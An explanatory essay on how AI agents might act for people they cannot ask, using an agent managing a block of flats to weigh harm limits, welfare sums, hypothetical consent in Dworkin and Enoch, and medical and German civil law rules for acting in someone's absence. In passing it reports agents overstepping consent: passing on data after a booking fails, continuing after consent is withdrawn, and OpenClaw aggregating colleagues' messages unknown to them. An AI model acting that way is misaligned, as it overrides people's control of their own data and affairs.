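# Hypothetical, presumed and proxy consent for those an AI agent cannot ask

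## Consent, harm limits and the people an agent cannot ask

Consent is permission that changes what one person may do to another. A surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to the operation, and a plumber may enter a home whose owner has let him in. Without permission, cutting the patient would ordinarily be an assault and entering the home a trespass. But sometimes the person affected cannot answer because they are away, unconscious, too young or not yet born. Ethics, law and medicine have developed substitutes for consent in these cases. AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, now need these substitutes too, because their actions affect many people who have never dealt with the agents.

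Suppose an agent manages a block of flats, where it arranges repairs and controls the electronic door locks. A tenant reports water coming through her ceiling. The owner of the flat above is travelling and is not answering calls or messages. The agent can unlock her door and send in a plumber, who will probably have to cut into the bathroom wall. If the owner had agreed to this, the decision would be easy. Without her answer, the agent must work out whether anything else can stand in for her consent.

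### What a yes does, and when it counts

Actual consent is permission that a person really gives, by words or conduct, and its effect is to waive a right. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully does this. For example, a homeowner has a right that others stay out of her home, so everyone else has a duty to stay out. Her consent releases the party she gives it to from that duty. She can waive only her own rights, so if a repair to her home will cut off the water to the flat next door, her agreement does not release the agent from any duty it owes that neighbour.

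Philosophers usually explain the value of the power to consent by the control it gives. Healey (2022) calls this the Gate Opener Model in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*. On this model, each person has a domain, such as a body or a home, and can let others in or shut them out. Healey thinks that, at least between people who are close, it also matters that the other person recognises one's say and acts on it.

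A person can say yes without giving valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent* treats three conditions as central: the person must have the capacity to decide, must know what matters, and must agree voluntarily. The owner lacks capacity if the agent asks her as she comes round from an anaesthetic. She lacks information if the agent mentions a plumber but not the hole in the wall. How much she must be told is disputed, and the law has three standards: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable person would want to know, and what this particular person would want to know, given her own, possibly unusual, priorities. Dougherty (2019) illustrates the need for voluntariness with someone who agrees to an avant-garde haircut because the hairdresser is threatening them with scissors. The hairdresser still has a duty to leave their hair alone.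 Likewise, an agent that got the owner's agreement by threatening to switch off her heating would not have valid consent.

Even valid consent covers only the act as it was described. A homeowner who agrees to have a pipe mended has not agreed to have her bookshelves photographed for the insurer. She can also withdraw her consent. In medicine, a competent patient's refusal counts even if she agreed several times before changing her mind.

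Agents make the limits of consent hard to enforce. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty specialists who met in Valencia in March 2026. In one of their examples, an agent booking a restaurant table gives the user's address to the first restaurant. The booking fails and the agent tries a second restaurant, but the first still has the address. In another example, a user withdraws consent halfway through a job, but another agent further down the chain carries on. *Anumati* (2026) finds a related gap in the protocols agents use to deal with one another, which specify whether one agent may call on another's service but not whether it may keep the results or pass them on.

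The conditions for consent get stricter as the stakes rise. A patient can agree to a blood test by holding out an arm, but surgery requires a proper explanation and a signed form. Similarly, opening up the owner's bathroom wall has to meet stricter conditions than closing a valve in her hallway.

### One limit for each person

Researchers who train agents by reward (reinforcement learning) already have a standard way to write "do the task, but stay within bounds". They call it a constrained Markov decision process. As *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) sets it out, each action in each situation earns a reward and also runs up costs, and each kind of cost has a bound on its running total. Give every affected person a separate cost account and the bounds become harm limits, ceilings on the harm an agent may do to one individual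 whatever others gain:

maximise V(π) subject to hᵢ(π) ≤ Lᵢ for every individual i

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and V(π) is the policy's expected task value. The harm to person i, hᵢ(π), is the expected sum of the harms cᵢ(a) that the agent's actions a cause i, and Lᵢ is the ceiling on hᵢ(π). Saving thirty-nine other flats does not raise the ceiling for the owner of the fortieth.

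A waiver changes one line of this. Let Wᵢ be the set of acts to which person i has validly agreed. The agent then leaves those acts out of i's account:

expected sum of cᵢ(a), over actions a outside Wᵢ, ≤ Lᵢ

A person may also raise the limit instead of removing it, as when the owner says that the plumber may do up to £300 of damage. The higher limit then applies only to the acts she agreed to. In both cases, the constraint hⱼ ≤ Lⱼ still applies for every other person j. An act enters Wᵢ only if person i has the capacity to consent, is informed and is free to refuse, and only if the act falls within the scope of the consent. Revoking consent removes the act from Wᵢ.

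All this presupposes some measure of harm. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm as the amount by which a person ends up worse off than the lower of two levels, a default and the level that an alternative act would have produced. If there is no shortfall, the harm is zero, and if there are several alternatives, the largest shortfall counts. In the leak example, with invented numbers, a dry and undisturbed flat (the default) is worth 0 to the owner, a leak left running is worth −30, and the plumber's visit, which leaves an unlocked door and a hole in the wall, is worth −5. If the only alternative was to let the water run, sending in the plumber does her no harm. If the agent could also have closed a valve in the corridor and left her at −1, sending in the plumber harms her by 4.

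In the first version the agent would need no waiver, yet most people would say it needed the owner's permission, or something in place of permission, to open her front door. So cᵢ must count intrusions on what a person has a right to control as well as losses of welfare. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures a loss that is also easy to miss when looking only at outcomes. A simulated assistant moves boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursues separate goals, and the study tracks how much the bystander's moves still affect what happens next. Depending on the test conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated layouts.

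### Why permission drops out of a sum

Another approach in AI safety sets no limits and adds other people's welfare to the agent's reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an early and clear example. Their agent earns its ordinary reward r₁, weighted by α₁, as it works. When it finishes, in some final state s′, it also receives a share of what that state is worth to everyone else:

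final reward = α₁·r₁ + γ·Σᵢ αᵢ·E[Vᵢ(s′)]

E[Vᵢ(s′)] is the agent's estimate of how well person i will do from s′ onwards, averaged over the different things that person might want. The factor γ discounts the future, and the αs are "caring coefficients", which set how much each party counts.

The method has useful effects in two tests. In the first, two agents need the same key. An agent with no care for the other walks off with it and scores −24, while the other scores −123. If the first agent returns the key, it loses one point and the other gains ninety, so it will return the key whenever its coefficient for the other agent is above 1/90. In the second test, the short way to an exit crosses a garden. A walker loses 1 point per step, and the gardener loses 20 if the flowers are trampled. The agent tramples them when the gardener's coefficient is 0 and walks round when it is 1. At 10, the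 agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third walker to take the long way.

If the gardener says "go ahead, walk across", the formula has no term for her permission. If she said it because she no longer minds, the agent can lower the 20 to 0, but it is then using her words as it might use a survey answer, to estimate her loss. If she still minds and is doing the agent a favour, the 20 stays and the agent walks round as though she had not spoken. Her refusal has no effect of its own either. If the short cut would save forty people one step each, and everyone's coefficient is 1, the total gain of 40 exceeds her loss of 20, and the agent crosses even if she says no.

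A defender of the sum could give her interests more weight, but that only changes how many hurried people it takes to outweigh them. The designer could instead add a penalty for acting without permission. Consent would then matter, but enough beneficiaries could still outweigh the penalty unless it were infinite, which would make it a limit.

Alamdari and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty. One of their variants gives the agent no credit for leaving anyone better off than at the start, so one person's gain above that level cannot offset another's loss. They concede that the agent might still do damage and then just enough good to make up for it. The agent's own task reward can also still outweigh what someone else loses. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent should contribute to "maximizing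 the social welfare of the collective", and summing gains and losses is a reasonable way to pursue that aim.

Newer work keeps much of this structure even when it addresses harm to individuals. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, imagine four patients who each need treatment twice. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but on average it leaves half the patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from a half to a quarter. Their method subtracts a penalty proportional to the harm rate from the outcome, so the designer chooses how much harm to accept for one more point of outcome. The method counts a patient who did badly after surgery as harmed even if they chose it knowing the odds.

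Limits can also cause harm. An agent that may never enter a flat without permission will let a leak spread through the building if the resident doesn't answer the phone. People who cannot answer become a practical problem because an agent under limits has to ask permission, whereas one that only adds up effects does not.

### Whose consent

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, proposed basing agents' conduct on consent, which Singh thinks AI researchers had used as a notion without studying it. In Singh's example, Alice agrees to let her agent post a photograph of her with her friends, but the agent must also get her friends' agreement. Ideally, Singh writes, everyone an action adversely affects, or might adversely affect, must consent to it. The conditions for valid consent resemble those in medicine and include some on the relationship between the parties,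 such that whoever asks for consent must not mislead or dominate whoever answers.

Taken strictly, the ideal gives everyone a veto. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) starts from a similar principle, that a commitment should bind no affected party who did not authorise it, and acknowledges that this amounts to a rule of unanimity. Majority rule is then an open relaxation of the principle. Under unanimity, the travelling owner blocks the repair simply by being away. Singh's list does not solve this problem, because its first condition is that consent be communicated in a way others can observe, and the owner has communicated nothing.

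Agents in actual use err in the opposite direction. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes "asymmetric consent" in OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their own accounts. If one employee links it to a shared workspace, it can combine the messages and schedules of colleagues who may not know it is there. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders who never interacted with it, but they leave the question open. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) holds that the consent of the person who delegated the task is not enough to make an action legitimate when it changes someone else's world. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a consent check fixed in the system that the agent cannot learn to relax. Such a check protects the owner only if the agent cannot give the missing consent itself.

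### Presumed, proxy and hypothetical consent

Presumed consent treats a particular person as agreeing, based on evidence of what that person wants. For example, an agent may have to decide whether to let a plumber in to mend a leak when it cannot ask the owner. She let the same plumber in last winter while she was away, and she has written to the agent that she worries about damp. The agent concludes that she would want the leak mended.

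Proxy consent is permission that one party gives on behalf of another who cannot decide. If the owner were in a coma and a court had appointed her brother to manage her affairs, he could give valid consent on her behalf. A neighbour who says "just go in" is not a proxy, because nobody gave the neighbour that authority.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement someone would give under stated conditions that do not hold, such as being awake, informed or impartial. The agent might consider what rule all forty owners would accept if none of them knew whose pipe would burst, and conclude that they would let a plumber in.

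Different facts invalidate presumed, hypothetical and proxy consent. A note from the owner that reads "never enter without me" rules out presuming her consent. The note need not affect the imagined agreement among forty owners, which never depended on her actual wishes. A proxy's permission is no longer valid if the court order has lapsed.

Writers use these terms loosely. "Presumed consent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, can mean that a person has presumably agreed in silence, or that she presumably would agree if she were able to decide. Critics reasonably call the first reading a fiction, since someone who carries no card forbidding treatment has not thereby agreed to it. The second reading is a claim that evidence can support or refute. Many writers call it hypothetical consent, but the evidence for it must concern the particular person's own wishes. Both presumed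 and hypothetical consent are forms of inferred consent, in which an agent concludes that someone agrees, or would agree, without that person having said so. Whether an agreement that never took place can permit anything is a further question, and the law has its own rules for the locked flat.

The travelling owner is the easy case, because she will come home, see the hole in her wall and say whether the agent judged her wishes correctly. With others who cannot answer, an agent has much less evidence of what they would want.

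| Who cannot answer | What an agent can go on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An absent adult | A settled will: past choices, stated wishes, standing instructions | An answer in time, though she can give one later |
| A young child | A developing will, and signs of willingness or refusal | Mature judgment; the adult who answers later may want other things than the child did |
| Future people | Needs that almost anyone will have | A fixed identity, since who comes to exist may depend on the act itself |
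| Animals | Preferences that show in behaviour | Any power to authorise, now or later |

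## Whether consent that was never given can permit an act

Even if the agent that manages the block of flats is right that the travelling owner would let the plumber in, she has not agreed to it. Philosophers disagree about whether the fact that someone would agree can make an act permissible. Most of them discuss this as hypothetical consent, but it matters just as much for presumed consent, because evidence of what the owner wants can replace her permission only if what she would say carries some moral weight.

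People tend to assume in everyday cases that consent that was never given can permit an act. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) starts with three such cases. A doctor gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because the patient would have agreed if awake. A state claims authority over a citizen who never accepted it, because he would have accepted it if he were rational. Someone holds a stranger back from an unsafe bridge because the stranger would want this if they knew of the danger.

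### A contract nobody made

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in his 1973 essay on John Rawls, *The Original Position*. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If someone signs a bad contract because she has misjudged her own interests, her signature is still a reason to hold her to it, but the mere fact that she would have signed gives no such reason.

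Dworkin imagines two people who discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would certainly have accepted a rule that such hands be thrown in if someone had proposed it before the game. But pointing this out only draws attention to how fair the rule is. If he could show that the rule was unfair, the claim that he would have agreed to it would add nothing. In another example, Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

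Enoch restates the objection in terms of powers. The power to consent, like any other power, has no effect until its holder uses it. On this view, consent that someone would have given cannot permit an act, just as water that would have been there in other circumstances cannot relieve thirst.

Dworkin made an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. In that case, it matters whether the man would agree to a transfusion. Dworkin thinks this helps to justify the treatment even if the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor for it. Unlike the seller of the painting, the man favoured the decision at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor made it, so he lost nothing by not being asked. The leak looks more like this case than like the painting, provided that the agent considers what the owner would say tonight about this leak. What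 she would have accepted when she bought the flat, before she knew what a repair would cost her, is irrelevant, just like the price the seller would have accepted on Monday.

### Whether her reasons do all the work

Another objection starts by asking why the unconscious patient would agree. Presumably she wants to live, and she cares about people and projects that she would lose by dying. But these are already reasons to treat her, whether or not anyone mentions consent. Enoch turns this thought into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it runs as follows:

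1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of her hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

The premises are hard to reject. Denying the second means saying that the patient would agree for no reason, yet people ask what she would say if she were awake or well informed because she could then respond to reasons. The third premise looks more vulnerable, because "in virtue of" might change meaning from one link in the argument to the next. A patient's motives could cause her to agree without being good reasons for treating her. Enoch accepts that this may block the argument in some cases, but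 not in the political one. If a citizen would accept the state's authority because it is rational to do so, both links are about justification.

Even if the argument succeeds, hypothetical consent can still serve as evidence. A person can ask what Jesus would do without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Similarly, an agent that knows the owner has always said yes to plumbers has some evidence about whether a repair would be good for her, even if it doesn't know why she said yes. Enoch thinks that cases like the unconscious patient require more than evidence, since actual consent does more than provide evidence.

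He combines the two objections into a dilemma, using a distinction from Waldron's *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism* (1987). Some arguments from consent appeal to a person's will, and others to the person's reasons. If hypothetical consent matters because of the owner's will, Dworkin's objection applies, since she has not exercised her will. If it matters because of her reasons, the agent can appeal to those directly and leave consent out.

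### Many reasons for the same answer

Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument up to its fourth line and denies that the fifth follows. He compares it with an argument about chemistry. A substance dissolves in water in virtue of its physical structure, and its solubility may explain some biological fact. Several different structures could make a substance soluble. If any of them would have had the same biological effect, the substance's solubility explains that effect better than its particular structure does, even though the solubility depends on that structure.

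The patient might agree out of fear of death, blind trust in doctors, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whatever her reason, then the treatment is permissible because she would agree. Actual consent works in much the same way, since a surgeon does not usually need to know why a patient signed the form. Enoch adds that her unfinished paper may give her a reason to accept the transfusion without being what permits the doctor to give it.

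This reply works only where it does not matter why the person would agree, as with conditions such as "if she were awake" or "if he had known about the bridge". Enoch is more doubtful about "if he were rational", because asking what a rational citizen would accept comes close to asking what there is good reason to accept. The reply therefore better supports presuming the owner's consent from her own wishes than deriving it from an agreement among idealised owners.

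Dworkin's objection needs a separate answer. Enoch starts by asking when a theorist may replace something actual with something hypothetical. His test is whether the replacement still serves the purpose for which the actual thing mattered. Hypothetical water fails because people want water to quench their thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. A theory of colour might pass. Suppose someone holds that to be red is to look red, but a white wall looks red under a red lamp. They can appeal instead to how the wall would look in good light, as long as their reasons for tying colour to appearance never depended on what actual viewers see. Applying the test to consent means asking why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose.

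### Five patients

Enoch looks for the answer in five versions of the transfusion case. In each, the transfusion would save the patient's life. Two patients are Christian Scientists whose religious commitments forbid it, two are terrified of needles, and one is a control with no objection.

| Patient | Answer to the transfusion | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Would agree if awake | The doctor may give it |
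| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Would refuse if awake | The doctor may give it |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse if awake | More troubling than treating the unconscious anxious patient; he is unsure whether the doctor may |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | Refuses | Perhaps the doctor may; he is unsure |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses | More troubling than treating the conscious anxious patient; he is unsure whether the doctor may |

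Enoch sees a difference between the two unconscious patients who would refuse, the believer and the anxious patient, even when their hypothetical responses are the same. Both would say no if they were awake, and Enoch can stipulate that a rational version of each would drop the objection. He would still see a difference if both turned out to be content afterwards. He also thinks it would be much worse to hide the transfusion from the believer than from the anxious patient.

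Enoch explains the difference between the believer and the anxious patient by the depth of their commitments, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's work on desires about desires. The believer wants to refuse, and she also wants to be someone who refuses, because her faith is part of how she understands herself. The anxious patient would typically be glad to lose his fear, or at least to stop it from deciding whether he lives. For Enoch, treating the believer against her commitment is an assault on her self. Unconsciousness removes the main obstacle to treating the anxious patient, since nobody has to hold him down, but it doesn't remove the main obstacle to treating the believer, which is her commitment.

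These judgements rest on intuition, and Enoch admits that another explanation might fit them as well. They also lead him to the awkward conclusion that the doctor should go ahead even though the unconscious anxious patient would say no. So the hypothetical conditions must not only make the patient conscious but also filter out the desires with which he does not identify, and someone has to decide which desires those are. Enoch suggests that we may not want the state to sort its citizens' deep commitments from their superficial ones. An agent that does this using a resident's messages and door records is at least as worrying.

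People often stop wanting what they are denied. Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that when injustice has caused this, the resulting preference is less autonomous. A tenant whose landlord has refused every repair for ten years may have stopped complaining about damp. An agent that takes her silence to mean she does not mind would be relying on a preference that the landlord helped to produce.

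### Living by one's commitments and having the last say

Consent protects more than a person's deep commitments. Enoch's daughter, worried about his health, sometimes refuses to pass him the salt. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy because she fails to respect that the decision is his, even though no deep commitment of his is at stake.

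He therefore distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. People have nonalienation when they live by their own deep commitments and others don't treat them in ways that violate those commitments. They have sovereignty when they have the last say over matters that are theirs to decide. The two usually go together, but if a dictator governed exactly as all the subjects' deep commitments require while giving them no say, the subjects would have nonalienation without sovereignty.

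Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. Nonalienation concerns whether the treatment fits the person's commitments, and it can fit them even if nobody has asked. If Enoch has sovereignty over the salt decision, his daughter has to respect the decision he actually makes, not the one he would have made in other circumstances. In the 2020 paper, Enoch describes having the last word on a matter and having the power to change what others may do by consenting as "close to being identical". That supports Dworkin's objection wherever sovereignty is at stake, since a power to consent changes nothing until someone uses it. It also explains why no hypothetical consent can make sex permissible in the face of a refusal, because what people want most there is the final say.

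Arthur Kuflik had already connected hypothetical consent with autonomy. But according to Enoch, Kuflik treats autonomy as a single value and so never explains how following a decision a person did not make could respect her authority to make it. Enoch agrees with Kuflik that hypothetical consent can matter without being necessary or sufficient for an act to be permissible. For example, it might make a wrong less serious, just as a punch is less wrong when the other boxer has agreed to fight, even if boxing is wrong.

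The account is least convincing on sovereignty when someone cannot answer. Enoch holds that once a patient is unconscious, sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way, so he sees no serious problem in treating the unconscious anxious patient. But he accepts that unconsciousness makes the sexual case worse, so losing consciousness cannot simply remove a person's right to decide. He also points out that a transfusion is for the patient's own good, that the reason for giving it is very strong, and that the mere absence of an objection may be enough. These points seem right, but they explain why it may be acceptable to act without the patient's decision. They do not show that there was no decision to respect. The travelling owner is a harder case still, because she is awake and would normally decide who comes through her door, but the agent cannot reach her.

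### The weak-willed believer and the absent colleague

If depth of commitment explains the patient cases, hypothetical consent may again look superfluous, since the doctor could simply respect the patient's deep commitments. Enoch answers that the commitment matters because it is deep and the patient's own. The doctor is not acting on Christian Science doctrine, which the doctor may think is false, and a Jehovah's Witness's commitment would have had the same effect. In Enoch's view, these commitments explain why hypothetical consent matters. Even if someone insists on treating the two as competing explanations, he thinks a defender of hypothetical consent gets most of what she wants.

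A weak-willed believer's deep commitments can conflict with what he would consent to. He is as devoted to Christian Science as anyone, but faced with death he would give in and ask for a transfusion. If he is conscious and asks for it, Enoch thinks the doctor should clearly give it. If he is unconscious, his commitment counts against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favour, and Enoch does not know what the doctor should do. Enoch finds it most plausible that this case differs both from that of a firm believer and from that of someone with no objection. He concludes that what the man would say carries some weight of its own, which is enough to answer the objection that hypothetical consent makes no moral difference.

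Japa Pallikkathayil gives a harder case, which Enoch cites from an unpublished manuscript. A colleague who is away from his office would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but he would resent it if you took the book without asking. His hypothetical consent is clear, yet taking the book still seems to wrong him. Dworkin said that the bleeding man lost nothing by not being consulted, but the colleague loses the chance to be asked.

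Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would want done to the colleague as he actually is, absent and unasked, instead of what the colleague would say. The adviser knows about the resentment and would presumably say to leave the book where it is, which is the right answer. This approach also corrects a mistake that an agent could easily make. An agent that has not reached the owner should ask whether she would want it to open the door without reaching her, rather than whether she would say yes if it did reach her. Many people who would agree if asked would not want the agent to go ahead without asking.

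The change has a drawback, though. The adviser's answer now depends on how much the colleague minds about having the last say, so the hypothetical question includes a judgement about sovereignty. Some philosophers also believe that part of the value of consent lies in another person recognising one's say and acting on it. If they are right, even an accurate private calculation cannot supply that part.

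The law has been more lenient about borrowed books. In an illustration in Indian Kanoon's *Section 403(b) in The Indian Penal Code, 1860*, a man takes a book from a friend's library while the friend is away. He has not committed theft if he believed he had the friend's implied consent to take it for reading. His belief about what the friend would allow covers only reading, so he commits an offence if he later sells the book for his own benefit. Even if he is not guilty of theft, he may still owe his friend an apology for taking the book.

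### When refusing would be wrong

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent cannot justify enforcement. If a stranger weeds her garden and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay that much, he has no right to the money. But she thinks hypothetical consent can show that a principle is justified, in the sense that everyone has reason to follow it willingly. Forcing anyone to follow it would need a separate argument. She also rejects the claim that the justification always comes from the underlying reasons rather than from the hypothetical consent itself. On theories like Rawls's, principles are just because people would choose them under fair conditions, and there is no independent standard of which principles are just.

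On Stark's view, an imagined agreement among the forty owners could show that a rule about leaks is reasonable, and even that the absent owner has reason to accept it. The agent would still need something else to justify opening the absent owner's door. Stark compares this to surgery, where an operation on an unwilling patient is not voluntary, however good the patient's reasons for having it.

Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, defends a bolder idea he calls normative consent. Consent can be void, for example when someone gives it under threat, and Estlund argues that refusal can be void too. If a person has a duty to consent to an authority and refuses, the refusal is void, and the authority binds them as if they had agreed. On this theory, authority can depend on what a person ought to agree to, whatever they would in fact say.

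Hagemeier (2022) objects that voiding a refusal only removes its power to block the authority and does not produce consent. He also thinks that whatever fact creates the duty to consent can establish the authority directly, without any need for consent. Enoch considers normative consent especially vulnerable to this second objection, because its hypothetical conditions are themselves moral ones. Its defenders can answer that an explanation is still an explanation even if something deeper explains it. That seems a fair answer to the second objection, but it does not address Hagemeier's first.

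The theory concerns duties to obey, and it is much less plausible as a licence to touch people or enter their homes. Someone who withdraws consent to sex purely out of spite may be acting badly, but the refusal still binds the other person. A householder who turns a neighbour away for petty reasons usually still has the right to keep him out. If an agent could void any refusal it judged wrong, an owner's refusal would protect her only when the agent agreed with it.

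### What this means for a harm limit

In the formula for harm limits, inferred consent could either change cᵢ(a), the agent's estimate of how much an act harms the person, or add the act to Wᵢ, the acts that person has agreed to. Which of these is legitimate depends on what the limit protects.

If the limit protects the owner's welfare, the agent should use inferred consent only to revise its estimate of the harm to her. In the earlier example, the plumber's visit leaves her at −5, which is 4 worse than if the agent had closed the corridor valve. Suppose her limit is 3. If her messages show that she hates damp and would hardly notice a patched wall, the agent might revise −5 to −3. The harm is then 2, and the visit is within the limit. But it matters why she would agree. If she would agree only as a favour to the neighbour below, and would mind the hole just as much, the harm is still 4.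 Her actual consent would waive the limit even if she gave it as a favour, but a prediction that she would give it does not. Enoch's argument from many possible reasons doesn't help with a welfare limit, because only some of those reasons bear on how well off she will be.

A limit may also protect deep commitments. Suppose the owner keeps one room for prayer and her religion forbids outsiders to enter it. Sending the plumber through that room might do little damage to her welfare and still be a serious wrong. On Enoch's account, the agent can respect this kind of limit without an answer from her, by working out what she is committed to and keeping to it. If the plumber only needs the bathroom and nothing she cares about deeply stands in the way, letting the plumber in does not violate this kind of limit. But the agent might wrongly dismiss a likely refusal as superficial, for example by classing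 her reluctance to have strangers see an untidy kitchen with the fear of needles. A written instruction or a practice she has kept up for years is much better evidence of a deep commitment than an agent's theory of her character.

If the limit protects her control over her own home, inferred consent adds nothing to Wᵢ. A more accurate prediction makes no difference, because even if the agent were certain that she would say yes, she still would not have said it. Perhaps the agent should open the door anyway, to prevent serious damage to the flat below. But then it is acting in spite of her right to decide, and it should give the damage as its reason, not her consent. Good evidence that she would agree could still make the intrusion less serious, just as a boxer's consent makes a wrongful punch less wrong.

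Most real limits protect several of these things at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists protection, autonomy, trust, self-ownership and freedom from domination among the main grounds for requiring informed consent in medicine. Trust depends on more than whether the agent is right. Residents who learn that the agent opens doors because it predicts they would consent may stop trusting it with their keys, even if every prediction so far has been correct.

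Often the agent could have avoided the problem by asking earlier. Stark points out that agreeing now to something that may happen later is actual consent, just as someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car isn't repaired in time has really promised. When the owner moved in, the agent could have asked whether it might send in a plumber if her flat was leaking and she could not be reached. If she had said yes, the repair would have been in Wᵢ before she left.

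## Presumed consent in emergencies and absence

If nobody asked the owner in advance, the agent has to act on its best judgement of what she wants or leave the water running. Surgeons, ships' captains and neighbours faced this choice long before software did, and the law developed rules for them. The rules differ in detail, but they mostly allow someone to act on presumed consent only under six conditions:

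1. Nobody can reach the person in time.
2. Waiting would cause serious harm.
3. The act serves that person.
4. Nothing suggests that the person would refuse.
5. The act is the least that will do the job.
6. Whoever acts tells the person afterwards and lets them take over.

### The emergency exception

A doctor needs a patient's consent even when time is short. *Decision making and consent*, the General Medical Council's guidance for British doctors, requires a doctor to presume that a conscious patient can decide, and to ask. The exception applies when the patient is unconscious or otherwise lacks capacity and the doctor cannot find out what they want. Section 630d of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, also requires the doctor to look first for a living will or for someone authorised to consent on the patient's behalf. An AI agent should be just as thorough.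 If an owner doesn't answer a call but her file also lists her hotel, the agent should try the hotel before concluding that she can't be reached.

The test in English common law is whether someone has to act while communication is impracticable, which does not require an emergency in the usual sense. Those conditions can last for months, as when a patient who cannot speak after a stroke still needs washing, dressing and dental care.

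For a patient who should soon wake up, the harm from waiting matters more. The GMC allows only treatment that is immediately necessary to save life or prevent a serious deterioration. Two Canadian cases illustrate this limit. In *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it. The court accepted that leaving it would have endangered the patient. In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean found fibroids and tied the patient's tubes to spare her the risks of another pregnancy. The doctor was liable because she could have made that decision herself after waking up. Similarly, the agent may have the leaking pipe mended, but it should not have the owner's old pipes replaced just because the plumber is there.

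The act must also serve the person whose consent is missing. English law separately allows some intrusions for other people's sake, regardless of what the owner would want, such as going onto a neighbour's land to stop a fire from spreading. The leak is a mixed case because the repair protects both the owner's floor and the ceiling below. If the water were harming only the flat below, the damage there would have to justify the agent's entry.

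The rules differ most on refusal. Under section 630d, urgent treatment without consent must be "in line with the putative intent of the patient", meaning what this patient would presumably want. So the section would not cover a transfusion for an unconscious believer whose faith is known to forbid it. English common law also rules out acting against a person's known wishes. But an emergency doctor often knows nothing about the patient, and the presumption then rests on the fact that most people want to live and on very little about this particular person.

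If several treatments would work, the GMC requires the one that least restricts the patient's rights and freedoms, including their future choices. This favours acts that are easy to undo. The agent should therefore close the corridor valve before anyone cuts into the wall, if closing it would stop the leak. Once the patient has recovered enough to understand, the doctor must explain what was done and why, discuss any further treatment, and ask for consent before giving it.

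### Who pays for the plumber

The Roman law doctrine of *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs, covered people who looked after the affairs of an owner who was away for a long time. It survives in sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code, which cover anyone who acts for another person without instructions or any other right to do so. If an owner's contract with her building manager already allows entry to stop leaks, the contract applies instead, and she has actually consented. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the duties and debts under these sections would presumably fall on the company that runs it.

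Under section 677, the company must do what the owner's interests require, taking account of her real or presumed wishes. Section 681 requires it to tell her as soon as it reasonably can that it has stepped in, and to wait for her decision unless waiting is dangerous. In the leak example, the agent messages her when it unlocks the door, and the plumber stops the water, but no one installs new tiles until she replies.

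The code also determines who pays if the agent guesses wrong. Suppose the plumber charges €400 and has to do €300 of damage to the wall, while the owner's usual plumber would have charged €250.

| What the owner wanted | The plumber's bill | The damage to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The repair served her interests and matched her real or presumed wishes | She reimburses the full €400 (section 683) | She bears it |
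| She had told her sister that only her own plumber may enter, and the agent had no way of knowing | She owes only what she gained, perhaps the €250 she saved (section 684) | She has no claim under section 678, because the company could not have known |
| She had written to the agent, "never enter without me" | She again owes only what she gained | The company pays the €300, even if the plumber was careful (section 678) |

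If the owner approves the repair when she gets home, the company can claim the full €400 in the second and third cases too, but her approval cannot show that she had agreed when the agent opened the door. Under section 680, someone who steps in to avert imminent danger to the owner is responsible only for intentional harm and gross negligence. Without this rule, a neighbour might hesitate to turn off the water for fear of breaking the tap.

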